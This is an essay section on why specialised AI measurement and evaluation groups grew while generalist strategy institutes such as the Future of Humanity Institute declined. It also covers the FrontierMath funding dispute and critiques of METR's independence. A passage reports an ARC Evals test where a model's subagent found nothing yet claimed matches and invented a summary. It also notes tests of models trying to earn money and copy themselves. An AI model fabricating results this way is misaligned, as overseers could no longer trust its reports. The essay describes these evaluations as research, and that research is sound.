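People outside the community relied on Epoch's work. Besides The Economist and the OECD, Our World in Data, a widely used statistics website, had featured its founders' compute research by the time Epoch launched. Epoch's later clients include the hedge fund Bridgewater, EPRI (a research institute for the electric power industry) and an investment arm of Sequoia Capital. Epoch aims to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would. Investors who pay those prices presumably care whether the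 numbers are right, and have no obvious reason to care about the far future.

Their use of Epoch's data shows that it spread widely, but not that it spread because Epoch looked neutral. The early users came when Epoch was still advertising its ties to AI strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, admired Epoch for a different reason. "Rather than speculating," he wrote, Epoch's staff "meticulously analyze empirical trends". Epoch printed this praise in an appeal for donations. Steinhardt was praising a method, which a group with strong opinions could also use. He also worked on AI safety, so his praise is weak evidence that outsiders trusted Epoch.

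The AI Policy Institute's polls also complicate this view, because they influenced the debate over SB 1047 even though the institute's position was obvious. Supporters of the bill didn't need a neutral pollster, and the institute brought in a skeptic, Dean Ball, only when it had critics to answer. Looking fair seems to have mattered mainly for persuading people who didn't already agree.

### The FrontierMath dispute

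Epoch's neutrality came under public attack in January 2025. Epoch had announced FrontierMath, its hard mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 25.2 percent, up from a previous best of 2.0 percent. Epoch revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark only after this result was reported.

The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* started the dispute by complaining that Epoch had not been transparent, even with people who worked on the dataset. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted mistakes. Meyer's (2025) Fortune article, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking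 scandal*, quoted a harsher judgment in its headline.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to all of them and to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it could not publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

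Epoch promised to disclose sponsors and data access from the outset in future. It was also finalizing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the others, that would suggest it had learned the other answers in advance. Such a small set can catch only blatant cases, however. For a model that truly solves a quarter of such problems, the standard error of its score on 50 of them is

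√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06,

so any score from about 13 to 37 percent would be unsurprising. Still, Epoch was answering distrust much as Porter would have expected, with rules that outsiders could hold it to.

Epoch kept its customers after the dispute. In 2025 it evaluated models for xAI and Google DeepMind, both competitors of OpenAI, and in 2026 it tested a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath itself. A rival would have little reason to pay for a test it thought OpenAI had rigged. The mathematicians may not have forgiven Epoch, and AI companies may want a score on a famous benchmark whatever they think of its maker. But if Epoch had depended mainly on looking neutral, the dispute should have harmed it more.

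### Doubts about METR

Outsiders sometimes thought METR had more authority than it claimed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes METR's statement that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR described its work on those models as informal pilots. The confusion is modest evidence for the neutrality explanation, since some people evidently wanted an independent auditor and assumed METR was one.

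Critics later attacked the impression of neutrality. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "such as METR" ongoing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a building that hosted some of them.

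Two months later, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced shared funders and staff across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, and linked much of the network to effective altruism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that the forum's independence standard did not address an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models. Ties to effective altruism had hurt the generalist groups, and by then they were hurting some evaluators too. In Axios, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to the movement.

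The attacks did not stop companies from using outside testers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this work while questions about the field's independence continued. Evaluators do not all agree that they should work unpaid, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation. But a company's choice of tester is poor evidence of public trust, because critics such as Gyges object to the company's control over the arrangement. Better evidence would be people accepting a METR result they disliked.

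## The view that the generalist groups were not displaced

A skeptic can reject the premise behind the explanations so far, that single-service organizations took over work from the generalist strategy groups. FHI closed after a long quarrel with its university, GovAI grew, and many strategists took jobs in AI companies and governments. The testers, data collectors and pollsters may have joined a growing field without displacing the generalists.

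If the new organizations had displaced FHI, its donors, staff or readers should have left it for them. When FHI began to shrink, its main donor was still willing to fund it, but the institute was no longer allowed to hire.

### How FHI came to close

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its staff were not philosophers. Ough (2025) quotes Bostrom in *The Misfit Prodigy* as wanting people who could work without "a very clear methodology or a clear paradigm". In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they felt they had to write papers other academics would recognize as research. Later donations came with fewer conditions and eased that pressure, but FHI still had to hire and spend through the faculty. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money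 into FHI's account, and staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails.

Several former staff members told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that relations between FHI and the faculty worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, with only occasional, negotiated exceptions, so much of Open Philanthropy's large 2018 grant stayed unspent. FHI also missed out on new funding. Jan Kulveit, who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, had an offer of funding to extend it worldwide, which he would have used to hire outside software engineers, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept.

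The freeze did a lot of damage because FHI relied on contracts of two or three years. By Sandberg's estimate, it offered an extension to only about 30 percent of the people it hired. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 40 people are on three-year contracts. About 13 contracts end each year, and if 30 percent of those people stay, about nine leave. Normally new recruits would replace them. Without recruits, the number of staff after two years is about

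40 − (2 × 9) = 22,

even though nobody has been fired.

FHI also lost its largest team in 2021, when GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the program for early-career researchers, resigned that August. By the time the senior administrator Tanya Singh left in June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI lost the ability to update its own website the same year.

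In January 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated his 1996 email, and it forbade him to contact his colleagues. His colleagues say the university would not discuss FHI's future with them, because that was a matter for the director. Bostrom returned in August, but late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 one researcher learned that FHI was closing when a university IT worker told him he would have to give back his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

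In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. It proudly described the AI companies, government agencies and non-profits that now study its topics, and did not suggest that any of them had taken its place.

### The university's side

Oxford has said very little about the closure. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson also acknowledged FHI's important contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The university sent Ough the same statement in reply to his detailed questions. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had given a more specific reason, a lack of operational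 capacity to manage FHI, and had denied that the 1996 email played any part.

According to Ough's interviews, faculty administrators criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. The faculty also had to pay the monthly charges for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". These offenses were small, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, so its administrative work can't have been trivial.

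The faculty and FHI also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty's "currency" was widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". A philosopher could reasonably ask why a philosophy faculty should put staff time into an institute whose main product was not such papers.

Most of this evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and the former faculty chair declined to be interviewed. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's article, receives money from Open Philanthropy, as FHI did. The order of events is well established, but the faculty's reasons for the freeze are not.

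### FHI's own mistakes

Sandberg accepts part of the blame. "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality," he writes, adding that FHI made several serious missteps because its staff misjudged how other parts of the university would take their messages. He also says that an informal way of working had suited a handful of researchers, but a group of 40 needed clearer management, and he thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to make that change gracefully.

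Cotton-Barratt was more specific in his resignation letter. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt meant the letter for FHI and its allies, but it eventually reached the faculty, though not through him. Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff said Oxford did not take this well.

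Looking for a solution, the senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university, and hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. None of these plans worked, partly because the staff valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at FHI for most of its existence, said at its farewell gathering that its closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than were needed to bring it about.

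### How local the causes were

The dates are the best evidence that FHI was not displaced. The freeze began in 2020, and Epoch and ARC Evals did not exist until 2022. By the time they could have competed with FHI for money or staff, FHI had lost its governance team and much of its ability to recruit. Its decline may even have helped the new organizations by putting capable researchers on the job market.

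The causes of FHI's end were only partly local. Ough notes that another young institute devoted to big questions, the Global Priorities Institute, survived in the same faculty, and he calls it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". The comparison suggests that a preference for work outsiders can assess contributed to FHI's end, though the preference was the host faculty's rather than the donors'. The faculty assessed research by its place in philosophy journals, so it would not have favored measurement work, such as a dataset on training compute, over a paper on AI strategy.

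FHI's way of working also made trouble with a host university more likely. Sandberg lists little hierarchy, very few planning meetings and a low regard for credentials among FHI's defining features. Those habits helped its researchers move between subjects, but they also left it without the administrative discipline that might have reassured the faculty. An organization outside a university can keep that flexibility without having to reassure a faculty, and GovAI had that opportunity.

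### GovAI's growth outside Oxford

For 2020, its last full year inside FHI, GovAI reported a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. Ben Garfinkel, who succeeded Dafoe as leader when GovAI left Oxford, reported that it had raised $3.8 million for the coming years and could now hire, raise money and start programs more flexibly. GovAI kept the subject, main donor and many of the people of FHI's old governance program, so the change of host probably explains much of what changed afterward.

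Open Philanthropy kept funding GovAI while it funded the measurement groups. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) records $3 million in general support in May 2023, a month after the foundation's second grant to Epoch. Epoch's grant was more than twice as large, but GovAI also expected a new commitment from the foundation, enough to cover most of its expenses for two years.

Later growth was much faster, as GovAI's annual reports show.

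| GovAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| People on its three-month fellowships | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications for the fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

GovAI's staff doubled in two years and its spending tripled, though the 2025 spending includes the one-off cost of fitting out a London office. (The director's introduction to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows as 74 instead of 81.) Six more people were due to start in January 2026, and GovAI planned to expand its 17-person research team by 25 to 50 percent during the year. It also planned an office in Washington.

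By the end of 2025, GovAI alone had as many staff as FHI at its peak. Their combined staff had probably dipped before that. At the start of 2024, GovAI had about 20 full-time staff and FHI was a few months from closing, so together they may well have employed fewer people than FHI had before the pandemic. Anyone who looked at the field in 2022 or 2023 would have seen the generalists shrinking as Epoch and ARC Evals grew, and could easily have thought that one trend caused the other.

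Other broad institutes also worked on AI policy. The AI governance team at Rethink Priorities became a separate organization, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. RAND, which studies all kinds of public policy, built up its own AI work. It received about $21 million of the Canary grant for dangerous-capability tests, more than METR, the specialist organization that shared the grant.

### What a broad institute does with test results

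GovAI now works on some of the same subjects as the single-service organizations. Its researchers have forecast how many models will cross various compute thresholds by 2028 and helped build a database of more than 200 surveys of public attitudes to AI. They have also formed a team for threat modeling, working out in detail how AI could cause a particular harm.

One of the team's reports, by Luca Righetti, takes up a problem that testers leave open. A test may show that an AI model gives useful help with dangerous biology, but not how much this raises the risk of an attack. Righetti combined historical cases, expert judgment and the rates of comparable events in a simple model. In one scenario, AI makes an extra 10 percent of people with a science degree able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them to plan an attack. The annual probability that a lone attacker causes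 an epidemic then rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. Righetti puts the cost at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about

12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

deaths in each epidemic. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar central estimates, though all of them were very uncertain.

More testing can create more work for a broad institute instead of displacing it. Righetti needed to know what AI models can do, and policymakers who read test results need someone to estimate what those results mean.

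### Where the strategists went

Some strategists had left for AI companies and think tanks before Epoch existed. In its 2020 report, GovAI already listed affiliates at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The OpenAI affiliates included Cullen O'Keefe, lead author on the windfall clause report, and Miles Brundage. Dafoe himself later went to DeepMind.

Governments recruited from the same group. Jade Leung joined FHI's governance program in its early days and worked with O'Keefe on the windfall clause. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government. Markus Anderljung, who runs GovAI's research, spent time on loan to the Cabinet Office and was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI has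 also lent staff to Britain's technology department and the OECD, and former fellows have gone to the US Department of Commerce and the EU's AI Office.

Fewer of the known moves led to single-service organizations. Besiroglu moved from FHI to Epoch, but the career of Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders, does not fit the idea of a strategist who gave up on strategy. His main job was at GovAI, a generalist group. According to GovAI, he arrived on a fellowship "with limited experience", became a research scholar and then joined the staff. By spring 2024 he had left to lead technical governance work at RAND, which has a broader remit than either Epoch or GovAI. Two other core staff members left GovAI for Anthropic in the same period, but they had run operations and research management, so their moves are weak evidence about the appeal of strategy research.

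These names come mostly from annual reports, where organizations have an incentive to mention their most successful alumni. GovAI's newer, more systematic figures show that about 60 percent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. However, the figures do not separate strategy jobs from measurement jobs.

If the known cases are typical, companies and governments took more strategists from the generalist groups than the single-service organizations did. That still left fewer people who could choose their own questions and publish the answers. An adviser to a prime minister may think about grand strategy every day but has to deal with the government's immediate problems and can't share much of their reasoning with outsiders.

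### Whether policy institutes count as strategy groups

Someone who thinks the generalist groups were displaced can accept all of these figures and still object that GovAI's growth is irrelevant. They would argue that an institute that advises governments and companies is no longer a generalist strategy group, however many subjects it covers.

GovAI's descriptions of its purpose give this objection some support. In 2021 Garfinkel wrote that it was helping "humanity" navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. In the report for 2025, he wrote that its mission was to help "decision-makers" do so. The change matters because decision-makers have their own questions, and GovAI reported a growing number of requests from them for expert advice.

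Its publications have changed too. In 2020 GovAI's researchers asked whether women's suffrage makes states less likely to go to war, and whether economic history points toward sudden, explosive growth. Dafoe justified this variety by arguing that nobody yet understood the technical or geopolitical nature of the problem, so the field needed many kinds of expertise. In 2025 the researchers compared the cost of building data centers in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and examined how European law might require companies to label what AI agents do. They also studied how outsiders could check that AI companies follow their own safety policies.

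The contrast is only partial. The 2025 list also includes work on how countries might share the benefits of AI, a concern that also motivated the windfall clause. GovAI's plans for 2026 included research on what happens when AI automates AI research, a question that would have fit FHI's agenda. Its researchers still cover far more subjects than Epoch's or METR's, but they now have a narrower use in mind for their answers.

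| Organization | What it studies | Dates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Any large question about humanity's future | 2005–2024 | About 40 staff at its peak |
| GovAI | AI governance, increasingly for decision-makers | Began inside FHI in 2017; left Oxford in 2021 | 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 |
| RAND | Public policy of all kinds, including AI | Since 1948 | About $21 million of the 2024 Canary grant |
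| Epoch | Data and forecasts on AI | Since 2022 | 13 staff in its 2022 report |
| METR | Tests of AI models and of companies' safeguards | Since 2022, at first inside ARC | About $17 million of the 2024 Canary grant |

The objection can also be put in terms of shares. Take Clarke's guess that around 60 people worked on longtermist AI governance in 2022, and suppose that 20 of them did free-ranging strategy research. If the field then grew to 400 people and the number of strategists doubled to 40, their share would fall from

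20 / 60 ≈ 33 percent to 40 / 400 = 10 percent.

A count of strategists would show growth, but someone looking for a job or reading funding proposals would see a field that had turned to other work. The invented figures are at least plausible. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose about 27-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its staff only doubled. Applications are a poor measure of a field's size, but they suggest that interest in AI governance grew much faster than GovAI could.

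The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about what "displaced" means. If it means that testers and data collectors took FHI's money or drove it out, the dates don't support the claim. If it means that a smaller share of the field now does open-ended strategy research, the claim is probably true, though governments, AI companies and the policy institutes' own clients contributed at least as much to that change as Epoch or METR. Until it closed in 2024, FHI was the main place to study questions such as the moral standing of digital minds or the physical limits of civilization, and its researchers could do so without first finding an official who wanted the answer.

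## Which explanation fits the dates and the exceptions

Each of the five explanations implies a rough order of events. For example, if single-service organizations arose because officials wanted numbers, their founders should have started work after officials began asking.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy research stalled as AI models became measurable | Each service begins soon after its subject can be measured | A service that people could have offered years earlier |
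| Funders preferred work they could assess | Grants come before the work, and generalist groups lose support | Founders who started without a grant, or continued grants to generalists |
| Policymakers wanted numbers | Founders respond to official interest | Organizations that started before that interest |
| Neutral-looking organizations were trusted more | New groups take no side and play down their ties | New groups that campaign |
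| The generalists declined for other reasons | Their troubles begin before the new groups exist | Donors or staff who left them for the new groups |

FHI's 2020 hiring freeze supports the last explanation, at least for FHI. Testing the other four explanations requires a closer look at how the new organizations began.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most official activity that created uses for model tests and compute data came in 2023, including the White House commitments in July and President Biden's executive order in October. Epoch and ARC Evals were already working before ChatGPT's release.

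Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* traces the organization to a group of volunteers who began collecting data in 2021. The founders announced it publicly on 27 June 2022. By that September, Barnes had three or four contractors and interns and was advertising for three to ten more contractors in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (2022). The contractors would simulate the outside world, as in a text-based game, while a model tried to earn money and copy itself.

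Sevilla gave a similar account of Epoch's origins in the podcast interview *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024). While working on his doctorate, he was surprised that nobody had systematically studied the trends behind AI. OpenAI had published an analysis of training compute in 2018, but he found little else. He and Pablo Villalobos therefore started listing about a hundred important papers and the resources used for each model. He mentioned governments only when Filan asked whose decisions Epoch's work might change, and he dated the surge in their interest to "the last two years". This is a founder's recollection, and curiosity is a more attractive motive than a search for customers, but the dates support his account.

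The dates also limit how much the main funder's grants can explain. Epoch's volunteers had started about a year before Open Philanthropy's first grant and had already published their best-known paper. The grant helps explain how a volunteer project became an organization with 13 staff, but the founders had the idea before they were funded. They may still have hoped for such a grant.

Neutrality is no better an explanation for Epoch's founding. *Making sense of AI* now describes Epoch as founded to explain AI "from a neutral perspective". That claim does not appear in the 2022 announcement, so the later description may partly reflect what Epoch became.

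### Whether the founders saw demand coming

Supporters of the demand explanation can reply that good founders act before their customers arrive. The best evidence for this is *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), a talk at an effective altruism conference that proposed writing a very good set of safety standards before governments became heavily involved. Friendly AI companies would sign up first, and then governments could make the standards mandatory. Barnes expected people to welcome a finished proposal because it would save them the work of writing one.

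Barnes clearly foresaw official demand by then, but she was speaking after ChatGPT's release, when much of her audience could have foreseen it too. Before the release, her team already wanted to create measurements that AI companies could base commitments on, such as a commitment not to train a larger model until they met a safety condition. On an early home page, ARC Evals floated the idea of certifying companies that followed voluntary standards. So at the start, she had companies most clearly in mind as customers. Her later plan went beyond predicting what officials would ask for and also aimed to shape it.

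Epoch's announcement gives some support to the reply that founders were thinking ahead, since it listed policymakers among three intended audiences five months before ChatGPT's release. Without more evidence, though, foresight is too flexible an explanation, because it fits almost any founding date.

### What each service needed

The three services had different requirements, so they could have started at different times.

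Collecting trend data required only published papers and patience. Having more models to plot made the trends clearer, but better models were not essential, and OpenAI's 2018 analysis shows that somebody could have started an organization like Epoch at least four years earlier. A more specific reason for the timing is Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI, which made the growth of training compute an input to an important forecast. Strategists then had a use for estimates of that growth, and Sevilla noticed that nobody was keeping them up to date.

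The public records have since become worse. Sevilla told Filan that leading companies had become more reluctant to publish details of their models, so Epoch had to do "detective work". For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch made one estimate from the chips Google probably had and the likely length of the training run. It made another by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute it already knew. Both pointed to around 5 × 10^25 operations, but Sevilla said the figure could be off by a factor of five. The plausible range was therefore

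5 × 10^25 / 5 = 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^26,

which runs from the European compute threshold to well above the American one. If ease of measurement had decided the timing, Epoch should have started sooner, when companies published more.

Model evaluations fit the measurability explanation much better. In her talk, Barnes showed what happened when her team asked text-davinci-003, one of the most capable public models of the time, to improve the program that let it use a computer:

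1. The model sensibly delegated part of the job to a copy of itself, which had to find where the program already kept track of how much text the model could handle.
2. The copy searched the file with a suitable command and saved the result.
3. The search found nothing. The copy opened the blank file, announced that it had found matches, and wrote an invented summary for the first copy to use.

Barnes said that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a model could replicate itself. Now her team could identify which steps a model completed and where it failed. This change explains why the tests began around 2022 rather than 2018.

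Privileged access mattered less at first, because Barnes's team could practice on models that OpenAI offered to paying customers, but it became essential for testing models before their release. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Barnes said that several companies had asked METR to test their models. Some mainly wanted a promise of a test on their own schedule so that they could say they had run one, but METR wanted to see the most capable models inside a company and to have its results reach decision-makers.

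Polling needed neither capable models nor access. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI, the FHI team that later became GovAI, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov, which the AI Policy Institute also used five years later. In the FHI poll, 41 percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it, but 82 percent thought that robots or AI should be carefully managed. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than people, 34 percent expected the result to be bad for humanity and 26 percent expected it to be good. Others also studied public opinion on AI, and Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a database of 218 such studies from 2014 to 2023.

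The FHI team called its findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and mostly just reported them, though an advocate of regulation could have made good use of that 82 percent in 2018. The team did expect the public to become more influential, as it had on immigration and climate change.

By 2023, the AI Policy Institute could name members of Congress with AI proposals, including Senators Chuck Schumer and Richard Blumenthal. It complained that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and it planned to use polls to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI safety. Polling methods had hardly changed since 2018, but there were now bills that a poll could influence, so official attention explains the institute's start date well. But the institute wanted to persuade lawmakers as much as to inform them, and it admitted in its own release that voters still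 cared less about AI than about other political issues.

| Service | What it required | Evidence that it was possible earlier | Best explanation for the start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend data (Epoch, 2022) | Published papers | OpenAI's analysis in 2018 | Strategists needed the number and a few volunteers saw that nobody was tracking it |
| Model evaluations (ARC Evals, 2022) | Models that could do part of a dangerous task | Little, since earlier models failed too early for a useful test | Models became capable enough |
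| Polls (AI Policy Institute, 2023) | Money for a survey | FHI's poll in 2018 | Congress began to consider AI bills |

The boundaries between these services have since blurred. Epoch AI now runs model evaluations and polls as well as its databases. An organization that adds services this readily probably specialized for some reason other than valuing specialization in itself.

### A data-driven think tank in 2019

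The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank whose semiconductor research Muehlhauser had found useful, was doing concrete policy research three years before the turn. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years, about 28 times as large as the foundation's first grant to Epoch. The foundation later recommended another $8 million for CSET, which it described as a think tank "incubated" by its first grant. Muehlhauser investigated both CSET grants.

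CSET's founders said they were responding to officials. Its director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence agencies' research organization (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny said that demand for policy analysis of AI "has grown much faster than the supply". He wanted to keep up with policymakers' needs on AI before moving on to other technologies. Official interest had grown over the previous four years, from about 2015, according to Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Security and Emerging Technology* reports that Matheny immediately hired a director of data science who had done similar work for the intelligence agencies.

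This case partly supports the demand explanation, since officials evidently wanted concrete analysis of AI and a large funder would pay for it. But both conditions existed by early 2019, so neither can explain by itself why Epoch and ARC Evals started in 2022. CSET's founders also set out to meet official demand, and they gave it a former senior official as director, a base in Washington and a promise of nonpartisan advice. Epoch, by contrast, began with volunteers and a spreadsheet, and ARC Evals began inside an alignment group in Berkeley.

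CSET did concrete work but was not a single-service organization, since it studied several subjects and gave advice as well as data. Explanations based on donors' and officials' preferences mostly account for a move toward concrete work. They don't explain why the newer organizations concentrated on one product.

### A generalist group known for its survey

AI Impacts poses the opposite problem. It studied broad questions, but its best-known product was its survey of AI researchers, which outsiders used much like a specialist's data. For example, Giving What We Can's donation page *ARC Evals* made the case for funding that single-service organization partly by citing an AI Impacts survey in which the median researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad outcome", such as human extinction, at 5 percent.

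Such a survey is easy to quote because a reader can check how the researchers answered without sharing AI Impacts' worldview. But it measures only the researchers' opinions about the danger, and they could all be wrong. They are experts in building AI systems and may not be experts in forecasting how those systems will affect the world.

The survey made AI Impacts better known but did not turn it into a polling organization. Its 2023 list of approaches to AI strategy, by Stein-Perlman, included acausal trade and digital minds among the topics worth exploring. A generalist group could therefore publish results that outsiders could easily understand and still ask broad questions. Sevilla told Filan that AI Impacts closely resembled Epoch but relied more on surveys and comparisons with other technologies, while Epoch concentrated on AI itself.

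Epoch may have become a separate organization because a database of new AI models needs constant attention. So do model tests, because the tools and tasks go out of date. Both are easier to run with permanent staff who do little else, whereas a generalist group can run a survey every few years between other projects. This is an inference, since neither Epoch nor ARC Evals gave this reason for its founding.

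Open Philanthropy kept funding AI Impacts, a generalist group, after the new organizations had begun. It supported AI Impacts in June 2022, the same month as its first grant to Epoch, and later recommended another $620,000 over two years, or $310,000 a year. Epoch's $6.92 million grant of April 2023 came to about $3.46 million a year, roughly 11 times as much, if it covered the two years for which Epoch had sought money. That gap could reflect the foundation's preference, but AI Impacts was smaller and may have asked for less.

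### A research institute that turned to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, changed direction without taking up measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but he soon became convinced that such AI would be dangerous by default. In 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on technical research. Researchers in its best-known program, agent foundations, looked for a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, which they hoped would help people build AI they could control.

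In late 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the main research effort they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 they put policy and public communication ahead of research. They thought technical work was extremely unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Later that year MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. It had considered fiscally sponsoring the team as an independent group, as it already did with AI Impacts, but its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work.

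One critic found this puzzling, since the point of a halt is to gain time for research. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He was glad that work on agent foundations would continue elsewhere.

MIRI had mostly done technical research, so its change is only indirect evidence about strategy groups. It does show that people who lose faith in a research program don't always turn to measurement. Unlike Muehlhauser's veterans, though, MIRI's leaders had made up their minds about whether AI progress should be faster or slower.

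Measurement is most useful to people who are undecided, as the earlier invented example of sign uncertainty shows. In that example, slowing AI down reduced the risk of catastrophe by 4*p* − 2 percentage points, where *p* is the probability that the caution frame is right. If a reassuring test result lowers somebody's *p* from 0.95 to 0.8, the reduction falls from 1.8 points to 1.2, and the advice doesn't change. For somebody who starts at 0.55, a much smaller shift, to 0.45, reverses the advice. A job advertisement, ARC Evals' *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, called a clear understanding of AI's dangers "robustly good for civilization". That argument would appeal to anyone unsure which policies would help, but MIRI already had a policy and needed people to support it.

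MIRI's new direction fits badly with the idea that the field was moving toward organizations that looked neutral. MIRI and the AI Policy Institute both took a side openly, and both began campaigning after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI. Like METR, they had an audience outside the old circle of strategists, but METR refused to act as an advocate.

### Records that could settle the remaining disputes

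Most of the unresolved questions are about what people intended before they had a public record to defend. Private documents from 2021 to 2023 would answer several of these questions.

Planning memos by the founders of Epoch and ARC Evals, ideally from before November 2022, would test the claim that the two groups anticipated official demand. The claim would be stronger if the founders named regulators as future users and chose measurements to suit them, and weaker if they discussed only AI companies or Cotra's forecast. An early plan for the AI Policy Institute could show whether Colson chose polling because lawmakers had asked for it or because he wanted to slow AI down and thought polls would persuade them.

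Full grant write-ups would show how Open Philanthropy's staff compared Epoch with other ways to spend the money. The short public description omits this comparison. Internal notes might show whether staff valued the data for their own forecasts, trusted the team, or found the proposal easy to assess. The notes on AI Impacts' grant from the same month would be especially useful for comparison.

A list of grants leaves out the proposals a funder rejected, so readers can't tell from it whether the funder preferred one kind of work. Suppose a foundation made 12 grants for measurement and three for strategy research. If 40 measurement groups and 10 strategy groups had applied, it would have accepted 30 percent of each and shown no preference. If 15 measurement groups and 30 strategy groups had applied, it would have accepted 80 percent of the measurement proposals and only 10 percent of the strategy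 proposals.

White House drafting records could settle a narrower dispute about who influenced the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Sevilla told Filan he didn't know how officials had chosen it, but he had "a big suspicion" that they had looked at Epoch's data and picked a level no model had yet reached. GovAI's Anderljung and his co-authors had published the same number three months before the order. Dated drafts and their attached sources could show whether officials took the figure from the strategists' paper, checked it against Epoch's database, or did both.

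## What strategic thinking was lost and what has been rebuilt

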